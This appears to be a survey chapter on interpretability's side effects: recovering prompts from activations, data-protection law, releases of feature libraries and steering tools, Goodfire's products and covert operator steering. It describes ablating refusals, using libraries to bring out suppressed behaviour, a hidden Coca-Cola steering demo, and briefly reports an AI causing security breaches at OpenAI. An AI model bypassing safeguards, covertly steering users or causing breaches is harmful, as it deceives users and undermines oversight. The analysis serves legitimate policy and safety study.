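Activations can also reveal the text of a message, even if the model has inferred nothing about its writer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that a transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same activation at the last token. An injective function always gives different outputs for different inputs. The result holds even though individual parts of a transformer discard information. For example, the normalisation step can turn (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same pair of numbers.

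The proof concerns which weights would make two given prompts collide. Suppose a toy model has only two weights, p and q, and computes p + q for one prompt and 2p for another. The results are equal only if p = q. On a plane where each point is a pair of weights, the pairs with p = q form a line. A line has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on it.

For a real transformer with weights θ, Nikolaou and colleagues study the squared distance between the activations r of two prompts s and s′:

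D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The transformer's operations are smooth enough that D is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line on the map. The researchers construct weights for which D is not zero, which rules out the first case, so random starting weights avoid a collision with probability 1. Training preserves this property because a training step can stretch or bend the space of weights but does not flatten a region with volume into a set with none.

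The theorem applies to transformers that predict text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a finite context length and smooth activation functions. It requires the starting weights to come from a continuous random distribution, and training to consist of a finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only for inputs that are real sequences of tokens, not for arbitrary lists of numbers.

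Computers also round numbers, which the theorem does not cover, so Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, even when the weights were stored with only 4 or 8 bits each.

Even when an activation is unique to a prompt, recovering the prompt from it may be infeasible. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, is also practically unique, but you cannot feasibly recover an arbitrary message from it. The researchers therefore also tested recovery in practice. From the activations of GPT-2 Small, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Some of these prompts were random tokens, so success did not depend on predictable text. With compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered 10-token prompts perfectly in about two and nine minutes,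 respectively.

These results required the model's weights and an activation for every token at one layer. In principle, the last token's activation alone determines the whole prompt, but the researchers leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from that activation.

### Storing and sending activations

Many services routinely handle such data, since a model computes its KV cache from the activations at every token, and some systems keep the cache for later prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that an attacker might obtain activations through leaked caches, shared computing systems or programming interfaces that return them. Their recovery experiments used activations, not caches, so they do not measure how easily someone could recover text from a working service's cache.

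It is safest to assume that a full set of activations is as sensitive as the prompt. A service that deletes a transcript but keeps the activations may still have the user's words in recoverable form. Similarly, if researchers save activations from real conversations to train probes or sparse autoencoders, publishing that dataset could amount to publishing the conversations. A single probe score contains far less information and cannot be used to reconstruct a message, but it may reveal a sensitive trait.

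The added risk depends on whether whoever has the activations already has the text. A provider that already stores the text learns nothing new by recovering it from activations. The risk is greater if an outside company receives activations on the understanding that they are anonymous, or if a service protects its caches less carefully than its transcripts.

### Documented and conjectured harms

The evidence for harm to users ranges from measurements on real conversations to plausible scenarios that none of these studies observed.

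| Harm | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped guesses about users | Documented | Errors on real ChatGPT histories, made from text alone |
| Different advice for different groups | Documented, but small on average | Real conversations followed by test questions |
| Recovery of private text | Documented in experiments | Short prompts, with access to weights and activations |
| Price discrimination | Conjectured | Models suggested more expensive items after steering |
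| Covert profiling with probes | Conjectured | The methods exist, but the studies did not observe a company using them this way |
| Targeted persuasion | Conjectured | Models adapt their replies to inferred traits |

Neplenbroek and colleagues measured differences in advice by adding the same questions to many real conversations. When users asked what salary to request, the statistically significant gaps between the groups that differed most averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000, and a conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. Because the topic is partly a proxy for the user's social group, removing a representation of gender or age would not necessarily make the advice fair.

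Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to price discrimination. As they gradually strengthened a model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. This shows that a chatbot could recommend expensive products to users who seem wealthy. An operator could do this deliberately by combining a probe with steering. The experiment is not evidence that any shop charges these users more for the same item.

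A company could similarly use a probe to estimate which users are anxious or trusting, and tailor the model's arguments to persuade them. Zaman and Garimella point out that chatbot companies are introducing advertising, which gives them a commercial reason to profile users. Since they can already do this from the text, banning probes alone would offer little protection.

### European data protection law

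The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes inferences, even wrong ones. If a company uses a probe to estimate the age of a user with an account, the estimate is personal data, and using it to evaluate the user counts as profiling. People can ask to see the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected and object to profiling for direct marketing. They can't easily use these rights if they don't know the probe exists.

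EU law sets stricter rules for data that reveals ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and for data about health or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveals a person's sexual orientation only indirectly. TalkTuner's four traits are not among the specially protected categories, but Neplenbroek and colleagues also studied ethnicity and religion, which are.

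The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. According to its Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Zaman and Garimella argue that removing names and self-descriptions from chat logs is not enough to make them non-personal. Their experiment shows that such logs still reveal traits, but country, gender and age bracket alone seldom identify a person. They also cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law overlooks the risks of inferred data. It is less clear how the law treats an inference that exists only in a model's activations and nobody reads.

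Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights count as personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that they do not, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December, saying that authorities should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, based partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

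Both opinions concern training data, whereas the activations from a conversation encode what the user has just written. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the data protection duties that apply to prompts should also apply to these activations. Recital 26 supports this most clearly for open-weight models, since anyone who obtains the activations can also download the weights needed to recover the text. With a closed model, an outsider normally lacks the weights, but the provider has them.

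## Releasing feature libraries and steering tools

Many interpretability methods need preparation, such as training a sparse autoencoder and working out what its features stand for before using them to steer a model. Companies and university groups often do this work for an open-weight model and publish the results. The published tools help researchers find and fix a model's faults, but they could also help someone bring out behaviour that safety training suppresses. The added risk depends on how easily people could get the same control without them.

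### What a release contains

Most releases consist mainly of trained autoencoders, with at least one for each layer they cover. Qwen's model card describes a set for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen team. An activation in this model has 2,048 entries, and each autoencoder has 131,072 features. One matrix computes the feature strengths and another holds the features' directions, so each layer needs

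2 × 131,072 × 2,048 ≈ 537 million numbers

The library for all 48 layers contains about 26 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has weights. But steering with one feature requires only its direction, a list of 2,048 numbers. The rest of the library helps the user find the right direction.

Training such a library is expensive. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) notes that good sets of autoencoders remain costly compared with probes or steering vectors. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters for the release, according to Endigest's automated summary of the announcement. Someone who downloads the finished files avoids that cost.

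Feature labels let users search for a concept instead of reading examples for thousands of features. The labels vary in quality. In one library for Llama 3.3 70B, one feature is labeled "safety and well-being" on Neuronpedia, while another is labeled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which doesn't explain what the feature represents. Users still have to test whether a feature does what its label suggests.

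Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse such libraries and steer open models without writing code or owning an AI chip. According to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a tutorial on steering, an organisation called Decode develops the site, and Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have contributed material. The site also offers circuit tracing, which maps how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones and to the answer, and a tool that ranks attention heads by how strongly they behave like induction heads. With Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, users could look up which features a prompt activates in Llama 3.3 70B. That model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, too much for most home computers.

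### The main releases

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in 2024 and a larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, in both their original and chat versions. It also includes transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP computes. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes researchers will use it to audit AI agents and develop defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had by then given basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

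*Llama Scope* (2024) presents 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Two months later, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) announced Goodfire's autoencoder for a much larger model. Goodfire at first offered access only through its API, but later published the weights. Goodfire turned to reasoning models in April 2025 with its work on DeepSeek R1. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) came out in May 2026, as did Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

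| Release | Models | Contents | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and some layers of 27B | Over 400 autoencoders | CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 autoencoders | Public weights and code |
| Goodfire's Llama autoencoders (2024–25) | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One autoencoder per model | Harmful features removed; safety researchers can ask for them |
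| Goodfire's R1 autoencoders (2025) | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Autoencoders for a reasoning model | Public weights |
| Anthropic's circuit tracer (2025) | Open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B | Code for tracing how features lead to an answer | Public code |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer | CC BY 4.0 licence |
| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Several open models | Training code, trained autoencoders, browser version | Public |
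| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 14 sets of autoencoders covering every layer | Qwen's own licence, with a ban on harmful uses |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Descriptions of individual neurons | Public website |

The CC BY 4.0 licence lets people use and change the files for any purpose if they credit the source. Qwen's model card forbids using the tools to generate harmful content, or to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research. Read literally, the second ban would rule out much commercial steering, although *Qwen-Scope* recommends its features as practical tools for developing models. Such a clause might deter a company, but Qwen cannot know what anonymous users do with the files on their own computers.

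McGrath and colleagues report that, before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the autoencoder features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so the share of harmful ones was smaller. Most of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of crimes, which the autoencoders had picked up from a public collection of chatbot conversations. According to Goodfire's model card for the larger model, safety researchers can write to the company for the removed features.

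### What people have done with the libraries

The Qwen team used its own library to make multilingual models slip into the wrong language less often. The researchers found features that are active mainly in one language, such as Chinese, and that grow stronger in the tokens just before a slip. They then fine-tuned models with a penalty whenever those features rose above their usual level in text that should not contain the language. Unwanted Chinese appeared in 0.81% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers after ordinary fine-tuning and in 0.22% with the penalty. The rate fell less for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.96% to 0.66%, but it fell by more than half in most of the tests.

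The researchers had less success using steering to improve a model's reasoning. They had hoped to generate better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps and sometimes made the text less fluent. They therefore steered the model towards endless repetition and used the results in training as examples of what to avoid, which reduced repetition faster than training without them. *Qwen-Scope* explains that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct answers. If that holds more generally, feature libraries are better suited to undermining a model's good behaviour than to making it more capable.

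Strong steering also makes a model less accurate. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for pirate speech. At a strength of 0.6, the model talked like a pirate and got most facts right, but not the galaxy's size. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, yet the language model grading the answers for style and coherence gave a high score. Someone who steered a model into giving dangerous instructions might also get incorrect answers without noticing.

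Prompting is simpler than steering with autoencoder features and often works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found that prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, with autoencoders behind both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) replies that people had been choosing the wrong features. The texts that activate a feature do not fully determine its effect on the output, and autoencoders steer well if users select features by that effect. Prompting is also less useful for getting past refusals, since the model may refuse the prompt.

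Small experiments show that steering a model takes little equipment once others have done the preparation. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B on a MacBook, using a Jacobian lens (J-lens) that Neuronpedia had published. The lens translates an activation into the words that the activation makes the model likely to say. Makwana used it in reverse to turn a few words into a steering vector. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviour, such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviour that a few words cannot capture.

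No one appears to have documented a case of harm caused with one of these libraries. That is weak evidence of safety, because a person who runs a library on their own computer leaves no record that others can see. But the best-documented misuse of interpretability, ablating refusals, doesn't require a library, because users can compute the single direction it needs from two sets of prompts.

### Steering with ordinary neurons

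A model's own neurons may also make trained libraries less necessary. Here a neuron is one of the parallel units inside an MLP. In most current models it computes two weighted sums of the activation, g and u, and combines them into a single number:

a = f(g) · u

The function f is close to zero when g is strongly negative, so g works as a gate. The neuron adds a · w to the residual stream, where a = f(g) · u and w is a vector fixed during training. If f(g) = 1.5, the neuron adds 3w when u = 2 and subtracts 3w when u = −2. Anyone with the weights can therefore look up w for any neuron and use it as a steering vector.

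Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated topics. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons look more orderly if one examines what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about both password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John", for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

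In the second part of this work, published on the same day through the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice:

1. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activate it most, an automatic description of it, and a reading of its vector w through the J-lens.
2. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search used this information to choose neurons for a given concept.
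3. To detect the concept, the researchers measured how strongly those neurons fired. To steer towards it, they used the neurons' vectors.
4. They compared the results with those of trained tools.

The neurons roughly matched the trained tools at steering. They generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually not trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned one.

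The neurons need no training, but finding the right one takes preparation. Shone and Dunlap relied on neuron descriptions, a lens and, in some cases, a capable agent. Libraries of neuron descriptions can save users much of that work, as labels do for autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes the research behind Goodfire's atlas for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The researchers also ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9%, so the strongest 7.8% were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

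The *Neuron Persona Library* is a cruder example that steers without a trained tool. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The largest pushes added a vector longer than a typical activation, and under strong pushes about a third of the replies changed when only the batching changed. Claude Haiku categorised the replies, and nobody has checked its labels.

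Other evidence suggests that autoencoders and transcoders are less special than they seemed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of the features a transcoder learns are "neurons in disguise". *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a roughly 20-hour project in which steering Gemma-2-2B through its neurons, without an autoencoder, worked for limited purposes.

### How much withholding would prevent

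Removing a feature from a library does not change the model, which still represents the concept. A user can compute a similar direction from the model's activations on texts with and without the concept, or look for a suitable neuron instead of collecting texts.

A feature that one developer removes from its library may still be available in another. Llama Scope had already released 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B when McGrath and colleagues described the features they had removed for that model. More libraries become usable if autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its fine-tuned versions, which Qwen's model card says is reasonable in most cases. But another library may lack the feature someone wants. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* notes that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points do not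 learn the same features.

Users can also train their own sparse autoencoders. One user trained *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders* for four layers of a small model, on 100 million tokens of text that included jailbreak prompts. *REINS SAE* offers autoencoders for two larger Qwen models, with average reconstruction errors of about 10% and 11%. According to its documentation, these figures do not establish what any feature means or whether it is safe.

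Withholding feature libraries and steering tools has more effect when they are harder to reproduce. Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, and few people can run a model the size of DeepSeek R1. Withholding labels also has an effect, because labels let users find features by browsing, even without example texts or a clear idea of what to look for. But a novice who only wants a model that doesn't refuse requests needs neither the tools nor the labels, because thousands of modified models are already available for download.

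### Four ways to release a tool

Developers can release everything, remove some features, give the full version only to people who ask, or keep the tool on their own servers.

| Option | Example | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Gemma Scope 2 | Nothing, once people have copies | The developer cannot withdraw it |
| Some features removed | Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B | Finding harmful features by browsing | Defenders lose ready-made detectors |
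| Access on request | The features Goodfire removed | Anonymous use, unless a copy leaks | Delays, and one company decides who counts as a researcher |
| Hosted access only | Goodfire's interface in December 2024 | Uses that the host notices and blocks | Users depend on the host and cannot fully inspect the tool |

Removing harmful features from a feature library makes it less useful for safety work. *Qwen-Scope* uses toxicity features to classify harmful text in several languages, and safety-related features to identify which training examples a model lacks. In one test, replacing 4,000 randomly generated safety examples with 4,000 chosen this way raised the model's safety score from 72% to 77.75%.

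Hosting a tool gives the developer the most control, because the host can see requests, block some of them and change the rules later. Goodfire, for example, moderated its paid service. But researchers who depend on a host can lose their tools with little warning. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. People who had downloaded the weights of its Llama autoencoders could keep using them.

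McGrath and colleagues justified open release in 2024 partly by arguing that the leading open models did not seem capable enough for autoencoders to make much difference to risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion. That argument has weakened as open models have improved, but the argument that substitutes are available has grown stronger, since people can now choose among several libraries or steer with neurons. Withholding a steering tool for a model that users can run themselves therefore prevents little, because the public weights already allow most of the same uses. Restrictions on a hosted service can achieve more when the model is too large for most users to run, because the host then supplies the computing power as well as the tool.

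## Commercial products that control models from the inside

A hosted steering service lets a company change how a model behaves without running the model or handling its weights. Goodfire launched such a service, Ember, in December 2024 and withdrew it about 14 months later. Ember gave customers finer control than a prompt does, but steering often made the text worse. Operators could also use it to influence a conversation without a written instruction. Goodfire's current product is for companies that train their own models.

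### How a customer steers a model

Suppose an online shop wants its support assistant to give shorter answers. The shop could write "be concise" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. With Ember it could have changed the model's activations instead. Following Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for developers, the work would have gone like this:

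1. Find a feature. The developer searches the feature labels for "concise", or supplies a set of short replies and a set of long ones so that Ember can look for features that differ between them. A third option, Auto Steer, takes a description of the desired behaviour and chooses both the features and their strengths.
2. Set the strength. This is a single number for each feature. Goodfire's own example sets two features for jokes to 0.5.
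3. Send requests. The shop's software attaches the list of edits to every request, in a separate field from the conversation. Goodfire's servers run the model, alter its activations as it writes, and return the reply.
4. Check the output. The developer compares replies with and without the edits, and can look up which features were active at each token.

The last step requires more than a drop in average reply length from 120 words to 60. The shop also needs to check whether the short replies still mention the deadline for returns and whether the assistant has become curt with upset customers. Neuronpedia says its steering interface returns the default and steered outputs together, which makes such comparisons easy.

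Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that prompts often force a binary choice, whereas a feature's strength can vary continuously. This understates what prompts can do, since a developer can ask for "about 50 words". But a number is easier to adjust than a sentence, and the shop could use a different strength for each of ten customer groups without maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire acknowledges that steering cannot add knowledge, so strengthening a feature won't supply the shop's returns policy if the model was never given it.

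Edits can also depend on what is happening in the conversation. In simplified form, with d the direction of the feature to strengthen, z the strength of a second feature that acts as a trigger, and t a threshold,

h′ = h + αd if z > t, otherwise h′ = h

An example in Goodfire's guide makes the model tell jokes when it talks like a pirate, and stops the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75. The company also suggested a support agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry.

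### From Golden Gate Claude to Silico

Many people first encountered steering through Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public chat with that version for a day. Bissell (2025) explains in *Why you should care about AI interpretability* that the feature normally becomes active when a conversation concerns the bridge or San Francisco. With the feature turned up all the time, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had announced the change, and users chose to talk to the altered model.

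Goodfire's Ember offered this kind of control as a service for two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At its launch, Goodfire named Rakuten and the AI testing firms Apollo Research and Haize Labs among Ember's early users. Goodfire also promoted uses other than changing a model's style. One strengthened the refusal feature whenever the model's activations showed signs of a jailbreak. Another read features without changing them, using three to classify the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy.

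Bissell, who worked at Goodfire, reported in 2025 that Rakuten was using Ember to detect personal data and that Haize Labs was using it to look for weaknesses in models. Neither use involves steering an assistant that talks to customers.

Goodfire did not give a reason for withdrawing Ember in February 2026. Switching models was probably one difficulty. Goodfire said its customers preferred writing prompts and moving quickly to newer models over investing in fine-tuning, but Ember's features were specific to two models. A customer who switched to another would have needed a new autoencoder and had to choose and test the features again.

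Goodfire's current product, Silico, began as an internal research tool. The customer gives it a research goal, and an AI agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that people can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *Goodfire*. The agent can use probes, autoencoders and methods for tracing a behaviour back to training data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the enterprise price at $1,000 per user per month. Goodfire also sends engineers to work on customers' models, which can cost millions of dollars. It planned special prices and grants for safety researchers.

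Silico is intended for customers who train or fine-tune models, including models for biology, robotics and vision. Ember's market, by contrast, included companies that only wanted a chatbot with a certain style. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced its 2026 funding round, describes a platform for shaping models during training (which Goodfire calls "intentional design"), monitoring them in use and extracting scientific knowledge from them. For example, it cites a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which researchers found by studying a model built by the company Prima Mente.

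Goodfire also sells interpretability as a way to make models more capable. *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page for Goodfire's Silico, promises better predictions and models that generalise from less data, and claims that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable." When a customer buys Silico for this purpose, the gain in capability is intended rather than a side effect of safety research.

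### Investors and OpenAI's interest

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Less than a year later, the company raised $50 million in a round led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which brought its total funding to more than $200 million.

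OpenAI then considered paying at least four times that valuation for Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the companies also discussed a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI has since named Goodfire as one of several outside groups that will assess its models from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

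These sums are good evidence that investors and a leading AI developer value the ability to explain what models do, but much weaker evidence of demand for steering. Goodfire raised its largest round in the same month that it announced the end of Ember, and OpenAI's interest followed incidents that it needed to investigate. The number of companies that pay for Silico also cannot be inferred from a valuation, and a company can explore a purchase without making an offer.

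### What steering does to the rest of the model

Anthropic tested steering more systematically after Golden Gate Claude. *Evaluating feature steering*, published in October 2024, tested 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. At strengths between −5 and 5 on Anthropic's scale, steering could change the model's answers with little loss of general ability. Beyond that range the model's accuracy fell, and at the extremes it could become unusable.

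They also found that a feature's label did not reliably predict its effects. Features that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the model's bias about age. One encouraging exception was a neutrality feature, which reduced bias on nine social dimensions without much damage to the abilities they tested.

Ember's Auto Steer had similar problems in a small independent test from January 2025. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares Auto Steer with adding an instruction such as "be funny" to the end of the prompt. The test covered ten kinds of behaviour, with 30 prompts each, on both of Ember's Llama models. GPT-4o mini graded every reply from 1 to 5 for coherence, and separately for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

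Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the requested behaviour than prompting, which left coherence intact. Using both together changed behaviour the most but also lowered coherence. In a typical failure, a model steered towards creativity and asked for a story about a magical forest got stuck repeating words like "ideas" and "creative".

Part of the problem was Auto Steer's choice of features. On the larger model, results improved when another language model picked three features from ten candidates instead. The study took a week and relied on a single AI grader, and Goodfire updated its software afterwards, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the results.

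Later research on steering gives little reason to think the trade-off has gone away. When Chen and Arditi steered a model against hallucination, it became much worse at recalling newly learned facts, and the Qwen team could not steer models into correct reasoning. Neither group tested a commercial service, but both changed activations while the model was running, as Ember did.

Developers also can't look up a safe strength. For McGrath and colleagues' pirate feature, a strength of 1.0 was too high, while an example vector in Neuronpedia's documentation has a default strength of 44. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector and the size of the model's activations. The online shop would have to start low, raise the strength in small steps, and test the assistant's accuracy at each step.

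Some failures are easier to fix by steering than by rewriting a prompt. In a demonstration of Ember, Bissell told a Llama model his email address and asked the model never to reveal it. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. Bissell raised a feature for sensitive information to about 60% above its normal level, and the model refused. The demonstration showed only one reply to one question, so it is not evidence that steering could keep a customer's data secret.

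### Hidden control by operators

In the talk, Bissell also demonstrated how an operator could influence a recommendation without the user noticing. Software monitored a Llama model for features related to drinks and consumer brands. Bissell asked which drinks go well with pizza, and the model began with a general introduction. When it reached soft drinks, the features became active and the software inserted an instruction mid-reply, telling the model that it was an assistant for the Coca-Cola Company and should recommend the company's drinks. The model then recommended Coca-Cola, in what looked on the screen like one continuous answer.

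Bissell thought the model would otherwise have suggested a generic cola, but he did not show its reply without the instruction. The example was an illustration, not a Coca-Cola advertising campaign. An employee could still find the operator's written instruction in this case, but if the operator strengthened a feature for the brand directly, there would be no such instruction to find.

An operator could use the same method to shift a model's politics, by computing a steering vector from left-wing and right-wing texts and adding a little of it in every conversation. Anthropic's results on bias suggest that such a vector might also shift opinions the operator did not mean to change.

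Operators can already influence models through system prompts and further training, so the added risk from steering depends on what it lets them do that those methods do not.

| | System prompt | Further training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the control | Written text | Changed weights | Numbers added while the model runs |
| Can a user get the model to repeat it? | Sometimes | No, there is no text | No, there is no text |
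| What an employee could read | The instruction itself | Training data and notes | Feature labels, if the vector has any |
| Easy to vary between users? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Easy to switch off during an inspection? | Yes | Only by swapping the model | Yes |

Steering can be adjusted as flexibly as a prompt but, like further training, adds no text to the conversation. It might also be harder for users to override. A commenter on *Mind the Coherence Gap* hoped that steering would resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, because steering acts on the model throughout a conversation, but wanted to see evidence. If steering does resist such instructions, a user would also be unable to cancel a hidden bias by asking for impartial advice.

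For most purposes, though, an operator with something to hide would probably use a system prompt. It works better, requires no special access, and lets the operator tell the model to keep the instructions secret. Steering becomes attractive when the operator wants only a slight effect, and slight steering also does the least damage to the text.

A slight steering effect is hard to detect from outside. Suppose a model recommends a certain brand in 50% of relevant replies, and steering raises this to 55%. An investigator would need about 1,600 replies each from the steered and unsteered models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A single customer sees only a handful of replies, and outsiders usually can't access the unsteered model.

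In a well-known case of political interference in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing the prompts. Users noticed the change because it was as crude as Golden Gate Claude's fixation on the bridge. A steering vector could have produced a subtler change, which publishing the prompts would not have revealed.

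### Safeguards and disclosure

As with its published autoencoders, Goodfire removed harmful features from Ember, including those for explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features. Goodfire also monitored and filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs.

These rules were designed to stop harmful content, but hidden persuasion need not contain any. A filter for harmful content would not block a reply that recommends Coca-Cola with pizza. Goodfire's published policy did not mention political persuasion or product promotion, and it did not require its customers to tell their users about steering. In the company's own example of discounts for angry customers, a polite customer would pay more than an angry one without knowing that the assistant had assessed either of them.

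A notice to users would have to describe the effect in ordinary language, such as "This assistant favours our own brands", ideally with a measured figure such as 55% of recommendations instead of 50%. Most users wouldn't understand "Feature 41,208 at strength 0.5", and even a feature's label can be misleading about what it does. The notice should also name whoever requested or paid for the change, and state whether the change depends on something the model has inferred about the user, such as anger or income.

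How prominent the notice needs to be depends on what the operator has changed. A line in the terms of service would be enough for the shop's shorter answers. If an operator has steered a model's politics or product recommendations, users need to see the notice next to the affected replies, ideally with a way to request the unsteered answer.

Some operators would not disclose everything, so an auditor would also need a record of the edits and a way to repeat requests without the edits. Saved conversations are not enough, because a service like Ember receives the edits separately from the messages. Keeping the record would be easy. Ember could already save a set of edits as a small text file, and Neuronpedia's paired outputs are close to what an auditor would want to see.

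A steering provider can write such conditions into its contracts, but only for customers who need its service. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can compute a steering vector and apply it without anyone's permission. Any duty to disclose steering would therefore have to apply to the company that operates the assistant, whether or not it bought the tool.

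## Whether interpretability advances safety more than capabilities

Goodfire sells interpretability as a way both to control models and to make them more capable. Since at least 2022, researchers have disagreed about which of these effects is larger for the field as a whole. The question matters most to people who fear that capabilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them, since they regard a capability gain as a harm that the safety gains must outweigh. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, instead count better performance among the field's goals, because it benefits the people who use the models.

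Among those who accept the question, some think the research helps safety more than capabilities, some that it helps both in proportion, some that it helps capabilities more, and some that it has done little for either.

### The record and the defender's advantage

One argument that interpretability favours safety is that researchers have traced few capability gains to it. Critics usually cite H3 or Hyena as examples, but the leading open-weight models use later designs. Most of the methods that reduced the compute needed to process long texts came from people working directly on that problem.

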